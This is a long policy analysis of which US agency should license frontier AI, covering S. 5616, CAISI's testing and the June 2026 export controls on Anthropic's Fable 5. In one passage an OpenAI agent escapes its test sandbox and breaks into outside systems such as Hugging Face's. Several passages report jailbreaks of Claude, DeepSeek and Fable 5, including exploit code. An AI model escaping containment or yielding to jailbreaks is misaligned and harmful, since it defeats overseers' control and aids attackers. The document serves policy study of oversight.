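# Which US agency should license advanced AI: Commerce, Energy or a new regulator

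## What a licensing agency for AI would have to do

A licence is official permission that someone needs before they can lawfully do something. The issuing authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. US federal agencies license new aircraft designs and new drugs in this way. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed the same treatment for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that the company supported licensing requirements. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would make a developer's licence depend on its programmes for managing risk, testing before release and reporting incidents. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an AI licensing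 process, lists both among the early endorsements. The proposals differ on whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new regulator should run the scheme.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted a licensing statute. The three leading proposals are Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft) and Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would put a new regulator inside Commerce, and describes only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime.

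### A licence and its look-alikes

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, defines a "license" broadly, as including a permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission" (National Archives text). "Licensing" includes granting, denying, suspending, revoking and attaching conditions to a license. A bill can therefore create a license without using the word. But the definition also includes registration, which an agency may have no grounds to refuse. The dispute over AI is about the power to refuse permission. Four other powers that are often called licensing don't include that power, or include only part of it.

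Compulsory testing is easy to confuse with licensing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. According to a summary by the security company ObjectSecurity, the bill would bar developers from releasing a model unless they comply with the programme's obligations. Those obligations are to take part and to hand over information. A developer that did both could lawfully release a model that had done badly in the tests.

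Notice before release only gives the government time. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of frontier models before release. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan welcomed the review in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) but asked whether the law could keep up. A month is enough to warn the operators of vulnerable software, but the order gives the government no power to block the release if the developer decides to go ahead.

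An emergency order stops a model but puts the burden of proof on the government, which must show that the model is dangerous, usually in a hurry and after the model is already running. Under licensing, the applicant must show that the model is safe enough. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act propose a similar power for "serious and immediate danger", according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

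The last proposal that resembles AI licensing, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI developers, rather than the developers themselves. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argued in a release republished by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would work better than fixed rules because AI is hard to measure and changes too quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counters that with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent. Auditors competing for so few customers also have a motive to please them. Private auditing can still support a real licence, as it would under the MONITOR Act, but only if a public official can refuse the model after reading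 the auditor's findings.

### The work in order

*Certified Safe* gives the fullest account of how a licence would work in practice. Salvador based the sequence on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, and assigned the job to a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration". The developer passes through a series of gates, and the most important ones come before training and before release.

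The agency must first find out that a model is being developed. Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. The usual figure is 10^26 operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach the threshold, so 25,000 such chips working together would take just under four months. Salvador favours this measure because computation correlates fairly well with risk, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an inspector can check it afterwards.

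The threshold could eventually cover too many models while missing some dangerous ones. Training computation has grown more than fourfold a year, so a threshold that no model had reached in August 2024, when Salvador wrote, would soon cover every new flagship model. Better methods also let developers get the same ability from less computation, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Mistral-7B, a late-2023 model with 7 billion weights (adjustable numbers), outperformed Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the point, because a small model can still use a great deal of computation if it trains on more data. Salvador would let the agency extend its oversight to models just below the threshold or models with novel designs. The European Union goes further, with lower thresholds and regulators who can designate smaller models directly,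 according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

For this work, the agency would need a law requiring developers to report planned training, the power to see the records of chip sellers and data-centre operators, and a few people to check the reports against those records. It would need little computing power of its own. A developer could lie about its plans. Salvador argues that spending on this scale is hard to hide, which is more convincing if the agency gets information from someone other than the developer. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed duties on computing providers partly for this purpose.

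A licensing agency would need the power to compel access to models, which developers now grant voluntarily. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing centre, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. In Salvador's scheme, a developer applying to train a model submits the model's architecture and training data, a timetable, predictions of what the model will be able to do at set points in training, and details of the security at every site that will hold it. The agency would also need powers of entry and inspection, and an exemption from freedom-of-information law wide enough to protect trade secrets. It would have to decide whether to test models on its own computers or the developer's. A model's weights are in effect one computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model,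 so an agency that takes its own copy needs computers at least as secure as the developer's. Inspectors who work on the developer's premises avoid making a copy but depend on the developer's machines.

Most of the agency's skilled staff would work on testing. Examiners have to elicit the worst behaviour a user could get from a model, which may mean retraining it or building software around it, and they need specialists in biology, cyberattack and nuclear weapons to judge the results. Some of that work requires security clearances. Because developers would run many of the experiments themselves, Salvador wants the agency to repeat a sample of them and to consider concealing which ones it has picked. The agency's testing capacity would also limit what the law could achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that a proposed testing gate at CAISI would constrain developers only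 as far as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. An agency that cannot keep pace with releases must either approve models without adequate testing or delay releases across the industry.

The agency would then have to decide on each application, with less precise standards than the FAA has for aircraft. The FAA requires, for example, that a two-engine aircraft be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent from 400 feet above the take-off surface. Even with such precise rules, the Airbus A380 needed 32 special conditions of its own. Nobody has a comparable figure for the risk that a model will help someone to make a pathogen, or will evade its operators' control. Salvador concedes that early requirements would have to lean towards broad principles. That leaves more to the judgement of officials and gives a disappointed applicant more to dispute. The agency needs authority to write binding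 standards, refuse licences and attach conditions to them. The statute must also specify what happens if the agency is slow to decide. The 1938 law that first required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to object. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

A refused applicant will appeal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licensing decision is an order and an agency's "failure to act" counts as agency action, so a developer can sue over a delay as well as a denial. Withdrawing a licence is harder than refusing one, because the Act generally requires the agency to give written notice and a chance to put things right first, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires otherwise. The agency would need lawyers, hearing officers who took no part in the tests, and a way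 to hear evidence that includes state and commercial secrets.

A licensing agency would have to keep overseeing models after approving them, because developers update them and connect them to new tools, and millions of users try things that no examiner thought of. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024, years after approving it, and Salvador wants an equivalent power to recall AI models. To use that power, the agency would need engineers to investigate failures and a law requiring developers to report them. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models, sets a 72-hour limit for such reports. An agency could recall a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not weights that the developer has published for anyone to download.

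Finally, the agency would have to punish companies that release models without permission, break licence conditions or falsify tests. The 2025 Senate bill sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, according to ObjectSecurity. That comes to $365 million a year, while *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. A company that expected a large commercial lead might therefore choose to pay the fine. The power to suspend a licence, or to obtain a court order shutting down the computers, would probably deter more, provided the agency has investigators and insiders can report breaches without losing their jobs.

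### Why control at release comes too late

Most licensing schemes apply at the point of sale, which suits products that do no harm before then. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives two reasons to doubt that AI is such a product. A model can leak or be stolen before release. Developers' own staff and paid testers also use models long before launch, which blurs the boundary between development and deployment.

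An incident in July 2026 supported the second reason. During an evaluation at OpenAI, an agent using two of the company's models, including an unreleased prototype, escaped its test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A licence for release would not have covered that prototype. In September a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". Government examiners would also need stronger containment, because they would run the same kind of test that the agent escaped from, with safeguards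 deliberately switched off.

The gap is widest for superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best human experts in practically every kind of intellectual work. The 2025 Senate bill, as posted on congress.wiki, would require the Energy Department's programme to propose options for "preventing or managing" its development. If such a system is dangerous, it is dangerous once it exists, whether or not anyone sells access to it. A licence meant to prevent superintelligence therefore has to apply before training starts. The agency also has to know where large numbers of chips are, which data centres could host such a training run, and what is running in them. Otherwise it will learn only about developers who choose to apply.

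Control at the training stage has its own drawbacks. The agency must rule on a model that nobody has built yet, using the developer's forecasts, and models sometimes develop abilities that no forecast included. Salvador would therefore have developers predict performance, with a margin for error, at a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the partly trained model. If results overshoot the margin, the developer must revise its forecasts and may have to tighten security. If a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the agency could halt the run. Each check adds delay and paperwork, and Salvador accepts that a first scheme might cover only release and add training later. That order would be reasonable for most risks, but for superintelligence it would delay control of training, the only stage that matters.

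### Three possible homes and four tests

The Department of Commerce contains CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology. The department's broader mission is to promote American business, including the companies it would license.

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, most of them run by contractors, and includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for nuclear weapons. The department has supercomputers and scientists with high security clearances, but no record of regulating software companies.

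Congress could instead create an independent agency outside the cabinet departments. Such agencies are usually led by several commissioners whom a statute protects from being fired without cause. The new agency could work only on AI safety, but it would start with no staff, computers or past cases to draw on.

Salvador considers the design workable in any of these agencies and uses Energy only as a concrete example. That may be true of drafting the law, but the tasks require very different things, and the candidates are not equally equipped for them. The first test is technical capacity, meaning whether an agency has, or could soon hire and build, the examiners, cleared specialists and secure computing that access and testing require. The second is existing authority, the powers it could lawfully use today, without waiting for Congress, to demand information, refuse permission or punish.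 The third is exposure to capture, the likelihood that its decisions will come to favor the industry's interests over the public's, whether through a conflicting mission, dependence on company expertise or officials' hopes of a job in the industry. The fourth is speed, the time from the signing of a law to the first decision that binds a developer. Hashim and colleagues point out that most measures in the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. At the fourfold annual growth that Salvador reports, the computation behind a leading model would increase about eightfold in that time.

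## The 2024 Senate bill for a review office in Commerce

In a letter of 16 April 2024 to colleagues who were drafting AI legislation, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King set out the choice between Commerce, Energy and a new regulator. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) addressed the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. It would require developers to notify an "oversight entity" before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to get a licence from it before release. Licences would be tiered by risk, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release, which would let anyone download it, while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers or have limited public use.

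At a September 2023 hearing, Romney had already asked who should run such a scheme. He said that a chief executive facing these threats would begin by putting someone in charge, and wondered whether that should be the Department of Homeland Security, which already had "so much on their plate", or a new agency (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation replied that no part of government had clear responsibility for stopping an AI that was "predictably going to get millions of people killed" (Poonia, *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*, 2023). Alstott thought that a new independent agency or existing departments such as Homeland Security, Commerce and Defense could take this on.

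The April framework left the question open and listed four candidates, with a short reason for each:

- An interagency body could draw on specialists from across the government and keep the main agencies in touch with one another. The senators' model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which, as MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce* explains, reviews foreign investments for their effect on national security.
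- Commerce could use BIS, its export-control bureau, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that contains the testing centre now called CAISI.
- Energy had expertise in high-performance computing, oversaw the national laboratories and had long experience with restricted data, classified information and national security.
- A new agency might suit risks that "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

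The entry for Energy is the most specific about what the department can do. It describes things a testing agency needs, while the entry for Commerce only names two parts of the department.

In December the senators nevertheless chose Commerce. Joined by Maggie Hassan, they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there. They also kept part of the interagency option. The office would have had to coordinate with eight named agencies, and *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, likened its reviews to those of CFIUS. The release gives no reason for preferring Commerce to Energy, but the most likely one is that Commerce already had NIST and BIS. The sponsors expected the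 new office to work with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and their bill identifies the chips it covers by their export-control classifications.

### From the developer's test to a prohibition

S. 5616 would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber operations. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to this definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them. In its response to the April framework, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, had urged the senators to let the regulator update the threshold itself. MIRI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a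 developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with an eighth of the computation, and the law would not cover the new model until Congress lowered the threshold.

The head of the office would be an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. The bill requires this person to have expertise in national security but does not require expertise in AI.

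Developers would do the testing. The Under Secretary would design an evaluation in coordination with the eight agencies, and anyone seeking to deploy a covered model would have to run it and submit the results with a written notice. The sponsors called this a "take-home test". It would compare the model's dangerous outputs with how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without access to any covered model. This baseline is fairly strict, because a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous covered model already on sale. It would loosen over time, however, because it includes models below the compute threshold, which keep improving.

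After receiving the notice, the Under Secretary "may initiate" a review. Officials would score the developer's results against a standard rubric, decide whether the safeguards were sufficient and check that the developer had met the Act's other requirements. They could also demand more material. The review would have to end within 90 days after the Under Secretary accepted the notice, and the developer would learn the result within another five days. If the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary could prohibit its deployment, and would have to explain why. The developer could then submit new material and ask for a second review, which the office would have to carry out within 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

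This right of appeal is the bill's provision most exposed to capture. Only the developer could appeal, and nobody could use the appeal to challenge a decision to skip a review or to let a model through. The Secretary, who also has to promote American business, could change a prohibition "as the Secretary considers appropriate", without finding any error in the technical work. A company that failed to persuade the examiners could therefore make a commercial or political case to the Secretary.

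Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaches of the Act's other requirements would bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the law. The prison term would apply only if the developer had earlier notified the office, because the Under Secretary could prohibit a model only after a review and could start a first review only after receiving a notice. A company that released its model without notifying the office would risk fines and a court order, but its executives would not face the Act's prison term.

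### Why the bill falls short of a licence

The April framework would have made release unlawful without a licence. The December bill, S. 5616, lets a developer go ahead after running the test and giving notice, unless the Under Secretary objects. The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval". The bill does not use that phrase but has much the same effect. To block a release, officials must find that the safeguards are insufficient, and if they do nothing, the release is lawful. The 1938 drug law worked in a similar way.

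It is unclear whether a developer would have to wait for the office's decision before deploying a model. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window, and the sponsors' summary also mentions one. In the bill itself, however, the 90 days limit how long officials may take, and the only express ban on deployment covers models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. The Secretary could issue regulations on timing, which might close this gap. Without them, a company could publish a model's weights the day after filing its notice, and a prohibition three months later would come too late to matter.

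The bill also leaves out most of the powers a licensing agency has after its first decision. It drops the tiers, and so the option of approving a model only for vetted customers. The Under Secretary could prohibit a model after reviewing a developer's request to deploy it, but would have no clear power to recall one that proved dangerous in use. S. 5616 is therefore best described as an optional veto before release. It still goes further than the voluntary 30-day review that President Trump ordered in 2026, because the government could block a release.

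Only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks could justify a refusal, and the bill forbids the Under Secretary to make developers test for any others. A model's tendency to escape its operators' control would matter only if it also counted as a cyber risk. MIRI had made this narrow scope its main criticism of the April framework, arguing that a capable model could cause a catastrophe even when its users meant well. It wanted evaluations during development as well as before release. Under the December bill, dangers outside the five categories could come up only in studies of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", the first of which the Under Secretary would have to send Congress within three years.

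In his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) had also argued to the senators for earlier checks. He suggested the 10^26 figure a month before President Biden's executive order adopted it. He wanted an independent assessment before training, regular tests during it and a final review before deployment, with a power to hold back models that failed. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The April framework required only a notice before training, and the December bill dropped that requirement.

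At the training stage, developers would only have to follow the office's rules on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and federal cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights, and report on both. Even these duties may not apply during training, because the bill defines a covered model as one "accessible to users in the United States". A developer could argue that a half-trained model has no users and so is not covered.

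The Under Secretary could not stop a training run or restrict a model's use inside the company. The bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could build a superintelligence and use it for its own research without having to notify the office.

### Fifty million dollars and some borrowed staff

S. 5616 authorises $50 million for the office without specifying a period, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. The amount is about a twentieth of what *Certified Safe* expected a single training run to cost by 2027. It might have been enough for the office's limited job under the bill, because developers would pay for the testing and officials would mostly read the results. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, employing 50 would cost $20 million a year. An office that built its own tests and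 ran them on its own secure computers would need far more.

MIRI had objected in May to letting AI companies grade "their own homework", and asked for external audits of safety and security. Some supporters described the bill as though it met that request. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, that the office would "evaluate and test" frontier models. Officials might have been able to do some testing themselves by demanding a copy of the model as additional "materials", but the bill does not require them to test anything or expressly give them the right to enter a developer's premises.

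The Under Secretary could hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 employees outside the ordinary civil service rules. This is one of the bill's better provisions, because AI companies pay far more than the government's standard salary scales allow. But examiners who are easy to dismiss are less protected when they recommend against a powerful company. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) praised the prospect of "a team of 50 technical experts", but 50 is the maximum for these special appointments, and the bill doesn't guarantee any. It does require the staff as a whole to have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

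Other agencies would supply the rest. Each of the eight would have to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. The list is less varied than it looks:

| Department | Agencies that would lend staff |
|---|---|
| Energy | the department itself; NNSA |
| Homeland Security | the department itself; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Commerce | BIS; NIST |
| Health and Human Services | the department itself |
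| Defense | the National Security Agency |

Borrowing staff is a quick way to start, and people with security clearances are hard to find elsewhere. But the bill doesn't specify what the borrowed employees must know, and an agency that has to give up one person has a reason to keep its best. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described a similar problem at the Senate committee's 2023 hearing. The centre had authority for 100 staff, but the armed forces assigned it people who may have known nothing about AI, and there was no course to send them on.

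The arrangement matters to the choice between Commerce and Energy because Commerce would depend on Energy for nuclear expertise. Two employees from Energy and NNSA could tell the office whom to call about a nuclear question, but the bill does not order Energy to make the laboratories' computers available. Energy would also have no vote. The Under Secretary must work with all eight agencies to design the evaluation, but would decide which of them to involve in each review.

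### Watching the computers

The bill would also require companies that own, sell or rent computing power to report, which would help the office find out when someone is building a model.

Owners of data centres with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second would have to report each centre's location and the owner's name. This is a high bar, since a centre running at that speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in less than 12 days. A centre with half that capacity would be exempt, even though it could train a covered model in about ten weeks at a third of its full speed. Owners would not have to report how many chips they had, who was renting them or what was running on them. The office could use the resulting list to plan inspections but not to detect a particular training run.

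Cloud computing providers and sellers of advanced chips would have to check who their foreign customers are. The office's standards would require them to record each customer's name, its ultimate owners and where it would use the product, and to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. The bill treats a company incorporated in the United States as American, so a foreign group could avoid the checks by buying through a US subsidiary.

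The December bill's rules on computing suppliers would also leave out American developers, the main companies that the office would oversee. Under the April framework, sellers and cloud providers would have reported large purchases or heavy use of computing by any customer, so officials could have compared developers' notices with the industry's sales records. The December version would help Commerce notice a foreign group renting American computers, but it would do much less to expose an American company that trained a model without reporting it.

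### Supporters, critics and the end of the bill

Supporters mostly praised the bill's balance. The Center for AI Policy thought it would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation", and cited the presumption of approval, the 90-day limit and the threat of prison. The sponsors' case for Commerce was partly economic. Reed said an office there would ensure that the country "keeps pace with technology and responsibly supports innovation". According to the release from Hassan's office, the new body would put national security first while keeping the US industry "dominant" over foreign adversaries. Commerce suits an office with both aims, but officials who are supposed to keep an industry dominant may be slow to block its most important product.

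Opponents disputed the need for an overseer in any department. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported in June that IBM was urging lawmakers to reject licensing and federal oversight of advanced models. Christopher Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm, and argued that many outside programmers would find more faults in an openly published model than one company could find in its own. His argument for openness has some force for ordinary defects but is much weaker for the risks in S. 5616. Anyone who has downloaded a model can exploit a fault that helps them make a pathogen, and a lawsuit after an epidemic would not reverse the harm. The article also quotes a report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that waiting for concrete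 harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

Romney had told Roll Call that the proposal was unlikely to pass that year, "because we move as slow as molasses". The senators introduced the bill on 19 December, with about two weeks left in the Congress. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee, and the American Institute of Physics' tracker entry, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no action after its introduction. The entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), marks it as defunct. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, the day Romney, its lead sponsor, left the Senate.

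## How Commerce has used its testing centre and export controls on AI

Commerce never got the power to block a model's release, which S. 5616 would have given it, but in June 2026 it used a 2018 export law to force a developer to withdraw two models. Within the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence but relies for testing on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no power to give developers orders.

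### A testing centre that depends on consent

The department announced the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was first called, on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. It put the institute inside NIST, which does not regulate companies, so the institute could ask developers for access to their models but could not demand it. The institute also had little money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in a March 2024 spending law, a fifth of what S. 5616 later proposed for its review office.

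Biden's order gave Commerce one compulsory power. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report to the department any training run above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their major models before and after release. That November the institute and its British counterpart published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattack, software development and the model's safeguards. The American testers got round the built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly known techniques called jailbreaks. Anthropic had released the model in October and kept it on sale. The institute could not have required it to do otherwise, though the model was probably not capable enough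 to justify a recall.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it new instructions to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign models, and guard American companies against burdensome regulation by other governments. In September CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The result is useful both to anyone choosing a model and to the American companies that compete with DeepSeek.

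In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing before release. Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) argued that the agreements were creating a practical checkpoint that serious developers could hardly ignore, even though no law required the tests. This fairly described the pressure on developers, but a company could still decline the tests or ignore the results. The 2026 bills in Congress would either rebuild the centre or bypass it.

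### How an export licence works

BIS has much stronger powers, all tied to exports. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and uses that threaten national security, and can restrict exports accordingly (*FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, federal district court in Washington, 2020).

A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to BIS. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application, and normally have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee whose chair comes from Commerce. A department that disagrees with the chair's decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the President. Under the regulations, each case should be settled or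 referred to the President within 90 days. Energy therefore has significant influence over export licensing, which it would not have had over reviews under S. 5616.

BIS can also send a company a private "is informed" letter telling it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment. The letters usually concern specific customers in China, and a public rule often follows.

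A company has few ways to challenge an export-control decision in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on judicial review and on notice before an agency withdraws a licence. Courts can still hear claims that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. FedEx made both claims in a 2020 case about its liability for illegal exports in packages it carried for customers, and lost.

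Congress did not write export control law to govern sales inside the United States, and an American's use of an American model involves no export. BIS reaches domestic activity mainly through the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign. A developer that could check its users' nationality could therefore obey an export control and still serve Americans. Export law also would not stop it from training a more dangerous model or using one internally with American staff. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations also exempt software that has already spread widely. The power may therefore be weakest against published weights.

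### Eighteen days in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement started the process that led to the executive order of 2 June, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the order, number 14409, gave national security officials 60 days to work out how to identify "covered frontier models" and to set up the voluntary 30-day review. Officials and developers would also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. The order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing or preclearance. An article in Just Security noted that to impose such requirements, Trump would have needed to invoke an existing statute or get Congress to pass a new one, and predicted that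 courts would quickly block any attempt to impose them without a statute.

On 9 June, before officials had finished the framework, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the government among those who tried to break the safeguards before launch but does not mention any approval.

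Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both his account and Anthropic's.

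Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A company that already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans.

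The administration and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the danger. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort". Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to check how much the jailbreak added. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested reproduced the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. This is the most specific evidence available, although it comes from the company with the most to lose. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

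CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce acted because of a supposed weakness in safeguards that its own experts thought highly of. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not explain how CAISI's view of the safeguards fitted with the order.

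Anthropic's engineers spent the next two weeks negotiating with officials. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of trusted organisations that wanted to use Mythos 5. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he reserved the right to change the terms. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but stopped more harmless requests. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

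Commerce had acted three days after the models' release. S. 5616 would have allowed 90 days for a first review, and an ordinary export application can take as long. Such speed is valuable when a model is dangerous, but Commerce achieved it partly by skipping steps that might have exposed a mistake. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place and said the rules did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments therefore lost the formal say they would have had over a licence application.

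Anthropic also had to negotiate to find out what it needed to fix. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames this on the lack of a standard process for judging a model's risks and the lack of proportionate remedies. Without those, officials could only choose between private pressure and an emergency export control. A licensing agency could have ordered Anthropic to block the technique within a few days while most customers kept their access.

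### A legal theory that no court has tested

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia will obtain an item.

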